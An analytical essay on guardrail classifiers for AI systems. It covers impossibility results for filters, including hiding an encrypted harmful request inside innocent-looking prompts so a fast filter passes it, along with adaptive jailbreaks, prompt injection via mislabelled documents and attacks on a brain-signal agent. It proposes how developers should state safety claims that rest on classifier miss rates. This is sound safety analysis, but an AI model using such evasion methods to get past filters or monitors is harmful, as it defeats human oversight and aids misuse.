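Researchers who work on images usually try to prove that a classifier is reliable within a region around each input. A classifier is *certifiably robust* at an input x, up to a distance ε, if there is a proof that every input within ε of x gets the same label as x. The distance ε might limit how much each pixel of an image can change, or how many words of a text an attacker can replace.

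A verifier could test every way of replacing one word in a prompt, since a 20-word prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 words give a million variants. Replacing two words gives about 475 billion, so verifiers need a shortcut. One is to calculate the range of values that each number inside the network could take, layer by layer. The ranges widen at each step, and in a deep language model they become too wide to prove anything. Another method, randomised smoothing, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the results. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the input can't overturn it. Kezins and colleagues note that smoothing works with large models but requires retraining the classifier on noisy inputs.

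Such a certificate does not cover paraphrases, because they change most of the words. "Where can I buy a cheap used car?" and "Any inexpensive second-hand vehicles for sale nearby?" ask for the same thing but have no words in common, so a certificate that covered up to three word replacements in the first question would not cover the second.

Making ε larger doesn't solve this, because changing a single word can also reverse the meaning. Replacing "prevent" with "cause" in "How do I prevent food poisoning?" makes it a very different question. A classifier certified to be robust to any one-word replacement in the first question would have to give both questions the same label, which would be a mistake. The certificate is still useful for typos and other edits that don't change the meaning.

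A classifier that can't label every altered input correctly might at least be able to notice that someone has tampered with it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this doesn't help as much as it seems to. Suppose a detector labels an original input x correctly, and for every altered input within distance ε it either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Then there is a classifier that never rejects anything and is correct up to distance ε/2. Given an altered input, it works as follows:

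1. Run the detector. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original x, which is within ε/2 of the perturbed input. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it is correct. The same reasoning shows that a code able to detect two errors in a message can correct one.

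Tramèr used this result to check published claims. A detector that handled 90% of images with changes of up to 8 units per pixel would imply a classifier that handled 90% with changes of up to 4 units. The best known classifiers handled about 79% at that level. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and later attacks broke many of them.

The theorem allows for a practical detector without a practical classifier to match, because the search in the second step would usually take far too long. The proof also needs a measure of distance, and nobody has a good one for harmful text. The theorem is mainly useful as a reason to be wary of claims that a guardrail reliably spots tampering when ordinary classifiers fail on much smaller changes.

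### What a filter can't do

Other results show that certain guarantees are impossible. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a guard that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, such a guard exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. One therefore exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against programs that would ever delete a file.

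The proof for programs relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. If we take any program that deletes nothing and add an instruction to delete a file after it finishes, the new program deletes a file only if the original stops. A perfect guard would therefore solve the halting problem. For rules like a ban on deleting files, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

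Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. The theorem also assumes outputs of unlimited length. If outputs have a maximum length, their number is finite, so a perfect guard exists in principle, though it might be a table too large to build. Perfect enforcement can also be practical if the rule is about actions. Software that intercepts every command before it runs can block each attempt to delete a file without predicting anything about the program.

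Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit that depends on computing power and applies to filters much faster than the model they protect, as most are. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but little time to create. The solver has to square a number r repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The creator, who chose n as the product of two secret primes, can use those primes as a shortcut.

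For example, with n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can divide 2^10 by 6 × 10 = 60, take the remainder, 4, and get the same answer from 2^4 = 16. When n has several hundred digits, nobody knows how to find the shortcut without the primes.

In the next step of the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The result looks like a string of random bits. Any program that writes varied, innocent prompts makes random choices, and the attacker uses the encrypted bits to make those choices. The resulting prompt looks exactly like an innocent one to anyone who can't solve the puzzle. A specially built model can recover the bits, solve the puzzle and read the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so if it passes 99% of innocent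 prompts, it must also pass about 99% of these.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior". The theorem proves that some models defeat every fast filter, but not that any commercial model does. In two further versions, the model works with the attacker by sharing a secret or publishing an encryption key, and even much slower filters fail.

The theorem doesn't rule out a filter with about as much computing power as the model, or one that reads the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probes do. It also doesn't prevent an ordinary filter from catching most of the attacks that people actually try. The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. That is a reasonable worry about models that only their developer can inspect,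 but the conclusion goes further than the proof, which is about specially built models.

They also prove a theorem about filters that read the model's answers. It covers filters with more computing power than the model, but assumes that judging the harm takes even more computation than the filter can do. That could be true of a long business plan whose effects only appear years later. The theorem doesn't apply to harm that a filter can recognise by reading the answer.

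A filter may also fail because the text doesn't contain the information it needs. Wan and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for gates that can't see everything relevant. Suppose two situations call for opposite decisions, and let d measure how well the available evidence distinguishes them, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

miss rate + false alarm rate + d ≥ 1

If a vaccine researcher and a poisoner type exactly the same question, and the gate sees nothing else, it can't tell them apart and d is zero. A gate that answers the researcher 90% of the time must answer the poisoner at least 90% of the time. More computing power would not help the gate distinguish them, but checking the users' accounts could, because it gives the gate more evidence. The developer could also allow only answers that would be safe to give to either person.

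### Judging the whole set

Wan and colleagues' main theorem, from September 2026, is more encouraging. It shows when a gate's guarantee can hold for every possible *generator*, their term for whatever proposes the actions, such as a language model planning an agent's next step. A developer with such a guarantee can replace the generator without redoing the safety argument.

The risk of a wrong acceptance grows with every retry, so judging each proposal separately usually isn't enough. For example, suppose an email assistant may write only to current employees, and its classifier wrongly accepts an outsider's address 5% of the time. Over ten independent tries with outsiders' addresses, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 40%.

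Now suppose that the software first makes a list of every address it will accept, and that there is a 5% chance that the list contains any outsider at all. The planner can propose ten thousand addresses, and the risk is still 5%. Wan and colleagues call this property *setwise soundness*, and prove that for the worst possible generator

P(an unsafe proposal goes through) = P(the accepted set contains an unsafe action)

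An unsafe proposal can go through only if it is in the accepted set, so none can go through if the set contains no unsafe actions. No weaker condition would work for every generator, because one that knows everything can find and propose any unsafe action in the set.

The generator must also have no other way to act, and nothing it writes may weaken the check. A rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence would break the guarantee, because a hostile planner would always report high confidence. Over a whole run, the chance of breaking the safety rule is at most

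Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Here Γ is the chance that the system's estimate of its situation is ever wrong, each ε is the chance that the gate computes the accepted set incorrectly at that step, and η is the remaining risk from the rest of the design, including the fallback. If ordinary software computes the set from the estimate by a fixed rule, every ε is zero. In that case, with Γ at 1% and η at 0.1%, the total is 1.1%, whatever the planner does.

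This condition is much harder to meet for a guardrail classifier that reads free text. Its accepted set is every text it would pass, so a classifier with no internal randomness is setwise sound only if it never passes a text it should block.

The theorem is more useful when the possible actions are few enough to list. A learned model could then help estimate the situation, such as who currently works at the company, and fixed software could determine which actions to allow. The error bound on that estimate would have to hold whichever planner was running. Wan and colleagues point out that a conformal calibration with one planner doesn't by itself guarantee that the bound holds for others.

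## How should a guarantee that depends on a classifier be stated?

No theorem yet guarantees that a text classifier will have a low miss rate against an attacker who can write anything. A developer whose safety claim relies on such a classifier therefore has to state that reliance in the claim. Car and aircraft engineers already have a standard format for stating conditions of this kind.

### Contracts between components

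An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees if A is true. For example, a brake controller might guarantee that the car stops in time, assuming that the sensors report distances to within half a metre. The guarantee doesn't apply if the sensors are less accurate than that.

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, a tool for calculating with contracts, used this format to work out how good a classifier has to be. In their example, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk, and a learned detector decides whether a pedestrian is there. From a model of the car, they calculated that

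P(the car behaves safely when there is a pedestrian) ≥ 1.58 · TP − 0.622

where TP is the detector's true positive rate, or 1 minus its miss rate, and is at least 0.6. A miss rate of 10% therefore gives a safety probability of at least 80%. At the shortest distance to the crosswalk, they require 89.1%, so the miss rate can be at most about 4%. The safety claim is now an explicit function of the miss rate, and whoever trains the detector has a target to meet.

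Incer and colleagues then suggest checking the detector against this target on a test set. That works if the test set resembles the road. A similar match is harder to ensure for a classifier that screens for misuse because attackers, unlike most pedestrians, try to avoid detection, for example by posing as biology students.

Contracts can also show when a learned component doesn't matter. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses an emergency brake that uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a learned camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both makers' conditions hold, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because it can't fall outside the range between the radar and laser readings. The developer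 only has to test the system in the remaining conditions.

Their tool labels the evidence for each contract as a proof, a test or an assumption, and combines the results. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, and the evidence for them has confidence c₁ and c₂, then both hold with

probability ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁ · c₂

In the brake example, the researchers assume with 99.9% confidence that full braking slows the car enough at least 99% of the time. If the system also needed a classifier that tests had shown, with 95% confidence, to be right at least 99.9% of the time, both contracts would hold together at least 98.9% of the time, with about 94.9% confidence. Combining the confidence levels this way requires independent evidence for each contract.

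Engineers often don't state their assumptions about learned components. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems such as robots and vehicles. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned the mathematical model of the system, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. The papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even though many of the systems used such networks.

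Learned components have no specification that a guarantee can cite. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a substitute called a perception contract, which researchers build from data. The contract gives a range wide enough to contain whatever the real perception module reports, at least in some conditions, and researchers can use it to prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane. Harmful requests have no measurable boundary like the edges of a lane, so for a guardrail classifier the nearest equivalent is probably a miss rate on a described set of requests.

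### Seven parts

A usable statement needs seven parts. Here they are for the virology classifier, with invented figures:

| Part | Virology example |
|---|---|
| The property | The assistant doesn't help anyone make a dangerous virus. |
| What the construction ensures | No prompt can make the virology module contribute while its switch is off. Without it, the model gave harmful help in 1% of tests. |
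| What must be trusted | The software that sets the switch, the labels on the training texts, and the security of the weights. |
| The premise about the classifier | It flags requests for such help, which keeps the module off. |
| The evidence for the premise | In November 2026, it missed 2 of 6,300 harmful requests written by biologists. For requests like these, the miss rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. |
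| The attacker assumed | Someone who can send requests but can't get the weights, and who hasn't adapted to this classifier. Of five experts paid to adapt, one found wording that reliably worked, after 30 hours. |
| What happens on a miss | The full model answers, and its help is useful about half the time. Nothing blocks the answer. |

The evidence for a guarantee should include counts, because "over 99.9%" could describe a test with 2 misses in 6,300 or one with no misses in 20. By the 3/n rule, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15% after the smaller test. The evidence should also be dated, because a new version of the classifier or a newly published jailbreak can make the figures obsolete.

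Li and colleagues recommend a standard form for the statistical part:

Pr_D( Pr_Ω(guarantee holds) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is over the data the developer happened to collect, and the inner one is over what happens in use. In the virology example, the guarantee would be that the classifier flags a harmful request, with α at 0.1% and δ at 5%. Because both probabilities describe chance, they don't cover an attacker who searches for requests the classifier misses, so the guarantee needs a separate part for attackers.

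Most readers will only ever see a summary, so the developer should write that too:

> The assistant rarely helps anyone make a dangerous virus if its classifier recognises the request. The full model answers any request the classifier misses. In November 2026, the classifier missed 2 of 6,300 harmful test requests, and one expert took 30 hours to find wording that reliably gets past it.

A guarantee that depends on a classifier should state that condition in the same sentence as the guaranteed property, because people quote single sentences. Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 loses its condition when quoted that way.

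### Three claims rewritten

Suppose a developer writes, "We removed the virology module for ordinary users." If a classifier controls the module, an accurate version is

> The virology module is off whenever our classifier flags a request.

The guarantee should use "off" instead of "removed" because the module is still there and the next request may turn it on. It should also replace "for ordinary users" with "whenever our classifier flags a request", since the classifier processes text and can't identify the user. Evidence for the reworded guarantee has to be about the classifier, like the miss rates that Turani and colleagues measured for their unlearning gate.

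A developer who deletes part of a model, as Jin and colleagues did, can say that they removed that part, but should say only that they reduced the hazardous knowledge, because some of it remained and further training brought more of it back.

The claim "Untrusted text cannot hijack the agent" needs a different correction when a classifier can upgrade documents to trusted:

> Text labelled untrusted cannot cause the agent to make a payment. However, a classifier can change a document's label to trusted, and if it does this to a malicious document, the agent may follow the attacker's instructions. We haven't measured how often the classifier makes this mistake, but adaptive attacks on four similar filters succeeded at least 71% of the time.

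The revised guarantee keeps the word "cannot" because the fixed check stops text labelled untrusted. It refers to "text labelled untrusted" instead of "untrusted text" because an attacker's email may have the wrong label. It names a specific action instead of "hijack" because the attacker may still be able to falsify a summary. The developer also states that it has no miss rate to report, which is much more useful than not mentioning the evidence.

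Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" could become

> The model behind Fable 5 has the same offensive capabilities as Mythos 5, but a weaker model answers requests that our classifiers flag. If the classifiers miss a request, the stronger model answers it. In tests at launch in June 2026, which included no attempts at evasion, the classifiers eventually flagged 407 of 410 attempts to develop a browser exploit. We expect them to withstand several days of attack by top experts.

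The revised wording replaces "provides no" with "has the same, but" because the safeguards restrict access to the capabilities without removing them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an *inability* argument, that the model lacks the dangerous capability, from a *control* argument, that safeguards prevent its misuse. The original wording sounds like an inability argument, but Anthropic's evidence supports a control argument. If the 410 attempts were independent, the three misses would support a miss rate of at most about 1.9%, and only for the classifiers Anthropic used at launch.

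### A guardrail with a stated miss rate

Some researchers already publish much of this. Liu and colleagues, whose classifier vets the clicks of a computer-using agent, name its miss rate as the residual risk and list four things they don't guarantee:

- The classifier can't detect harm in text that the agent types, such as an email or a command.
- It judges each click separately, so it can miss a harmful sequence of harmless-looking clicks.
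- They haven't modelled an attacker who tries to fool it.
- It recognises only the kinds of buttons and intentions in its collection of examples.

A buyer can learn more from this list than from a single accuracy figure. For example, a buyer whose agent mostly types commands can see that the guardrail doesn't suit their use.

The miss rates need more context. The system compares the area around each click with pictures of permitted and forbidden buttons, and compares the agent's written reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. It blocks the click if either comparison suggests danger. The four published rates come from quite different tests:

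| Test | Missed | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in a simulated security dashboard | 0 of 5 | 45% |
| Dangerous uses of ordinary buttons such as "Send" | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| Harmful written instructions | 4 of 99 | 9% |
| Clicks on the wrong item in real screenshots | 12.6% of 780 | Not calculated, since each screenshot supplied three clicks |

The upper limits are calculated here from the published counts and assume independent cases. They make the two zeros look much less impressive than the 4%. The tests also used different versions of the classifier, and the third used only the text comparison. When Liu and colleagues built the collection of examples from a different benchmark, the classifier flagged every harmless instruction, so a buyer with unusual software would have to remeasure the rates.

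The paper's guarantee could also be clearer about what must be trusted. The paper treats the agent's own software as untrusted, but the classifier reads a screenshot and the agent's reasoning. The guarantee therefore requires that both reach the classifier without that software changing them.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Even an honest developer can choose a misleading statistic after seeing the results. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (Tai, 2026) proposes a "route-safety audit contract" that specifies four things before a test: what to log for each case, which cases to count, what event to look for, and what result counts as a pass.

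One example is an AI agent that takes commands from brain signals. A person moves or imagines moving their left or right fist, a trained decoder turns the recording into a command, and the agent carries it out. As a safeguard, the agent acts only if a second decoder agrees with the first. How often the two agree in normal use doesn't show what happens when an attacker alters the signal they both read. In tests on recorded signals with harmless tools, the safeguard let through about 81% of ordinary commands, but under one such attack the agent carried out the attacker's command every time.

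Tai counts only cases in which the person intended something other than what the attacker wanted. Otherwise, an attacker who wanted "left" would get credit whenever the person had also chosen "left". He also proves that if certain data are missing from the log, no later analysis can determine whether an attack succeeded. If the log lacks the second decoder's output under attack, for example, two runs can have identical logs even though the attack succeeded in only one of them.

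He also tested a separate confirmation signal, with a threshold set by a conformal method. The target false acceptance rate was 10%, but the measured rate was 11.9%, and the system carried out about 45% of genuine commands. When the attacker could also alter the confirmation signal, nearly every false command got through. A description of the assumed attacker therefore has to specify which inputs the attacker controls.

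For the virology classifier, the log would record each request, the classifier's version, score and threshold, whether the module was on, and a judgement of the reply. A miss would be a harmful request for which the module was on. Before running the test, the developer could set the pass rule at no more than 2 misses in 6,300 harmful requests. If the classifier fails, the developer can improve it but has to test it again on new requests.

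### From a statement to a safety case

The seven parts describe a risk without showing that it is acceptable. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. Its top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise this risk above a set threshold. Smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence.

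The attacker is defined as a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The red team must be more skilled on average than this attacker, have at least the same resources, and receive large payments for success. The developer may not train the safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the routine patching that real users' attempts would also trigger.

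The main measurement is the time it takes to get past the safeguards, which they put into the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests a novice needs answered, and Q is how many they would make per day without safeguards. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those answers past the safeguards, and the two p's are the chances of success with and without safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers, at 10 a day, and evasion adds 40 days. Their chance of success after 50 days is what it would have been after 10 days without safeguards, and fewer people will persist for 50 days. If the novice finds wording that works for every request, E(r) stops growing after the first answer.

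This handles attackers' learning much better than a miss rate does. The developer also keeps testing after release, and promises to correct any rise in risk within a month. In the example simulation, risk exceeds the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough. A month would be far too slow if one answer were enough to cause harm, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify in such cases. They also say that some of the model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose cautious figures. Much of the evidence would be expert judgement, so two careful developers could reach quite different totals.

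The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar five-step process. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is sufficient. AISI wants third parties to produce or review the evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers are exploring documentation modelled on safety cases. The online post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's evidence on biological misuse as decent but short of a full safety case.

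### Doesn't every guarantee have premises?

A developer might object that it is unfair to require seven parts in a guarantee that depends on a classifier, because all security rests on assumptions. Encryption, for example, is safe only if certain mathematical problems are hard, and nobody has proved that they are.

The premises differ in how people test them, how attackers defeat them and how they go out of date:

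| Premise | How people test it | What an attacker must do | What makes it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key is too hard to find | Researchers attack a precisely defined problem | Find a much faster method, or steal the key | Better algorithms and new kinds of computer |
| A fixed rule matches the policy | Software can often check every case | Find a case the rule omits, or change the rule | A new policy |
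| A classifier flags harmful requests | Testers try a sample of requests | Find one wording that gets through | New jailbreaks, new uses, and changes to the classifier or the model |

If guessing is the best attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key, an attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ different keys, about a trillion trillion, finds the right one with probability 2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 280 trillion. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work while barely affecting the user. If a classifier misses each attack independently with probability 0.1%, an attacker who makes a thousand tries has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A developer can make the attack harder by lowering the threshold for blocking, but this also blocks more legitimate users.

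A cryptographer's assumption that a problem is hard may well be true, although such assumptions sometimes fail suddenly, and a failure can affect everyone who uses the same scheme. The assumption that a classifier flags every harmful request is usually already false, and the developer often has examples that prove it. The developer can therefore claim only that failures occur at some rate and take some amount of work to find, and this claim is meaningless unless it includes figures, a date and a description of the attacker.

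The objection is correct that the format shouldn't be only for classifiers. Cryptographers already state which problem they assume is hard and how long the key is. Huang and Singh make separate claims about their private experts and give evidence for each, which shows that AI developers can be equally specific when no classifier is involved.

### Would published error rates help attackers?

Attackers can learn from a published miss rate. From a rate of 0.1%, they could estimate that they would need about a thousand tries, and figures from several companies would help them choose which one to attack first. A breakdown by language or subject would be worse, because they could use it to find the classifier's weak spots. Publishing the test requests would also let developers train on them, which would spoil the test. Secrecy of this kind has precedent. techUK (2024), a British trade association,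 reported that the UK institute would keep its testing methods confidential "to prevent manipulation" while publishing selected results.

The case for publishing is that most people, unlike attackers, can't find out much for themselves. An attacker with a few accounts can try a thousand requests in a night. A hospital choosing an assistant probably won't, and may not be allowed to. The advocacy group CDT (2024), in comments to the US government's AI safety institute, asked it to encourage developers to document how robust their guardrails are. CDT also wanted guidance on how developers should communicate the uncertainty in those assessments to companies that build on their models.

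Cryptographers usually design systems on the assumption that the attacker knows everything except the key. A classifier has no key, so its developer has a better reason than a cryptographer does to keep some details private. However, the developer can publish the overall miss rate and the number of tests without revealing which requests get through. Anthropic could add the number of cases behind its "over 99%" figure without giving attackers any wording that would help them get past the classifier.

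Developers can reasonably publish all seven parts with overall figures, and give the test requests, breakdowns and successful attacks only to outside evaluators. AISI suggests a similar split, with full justifications for relevant third parties and redacted versions for the public. The public version should still disclose that a classifier is involved, unlike Fable 5's original hidden safeguard. A developer who thinks even the overall rate is too sensitive can write "this protection depends on a classifier whose miss rate we don't publish", and customers can decide how much to rely on it.
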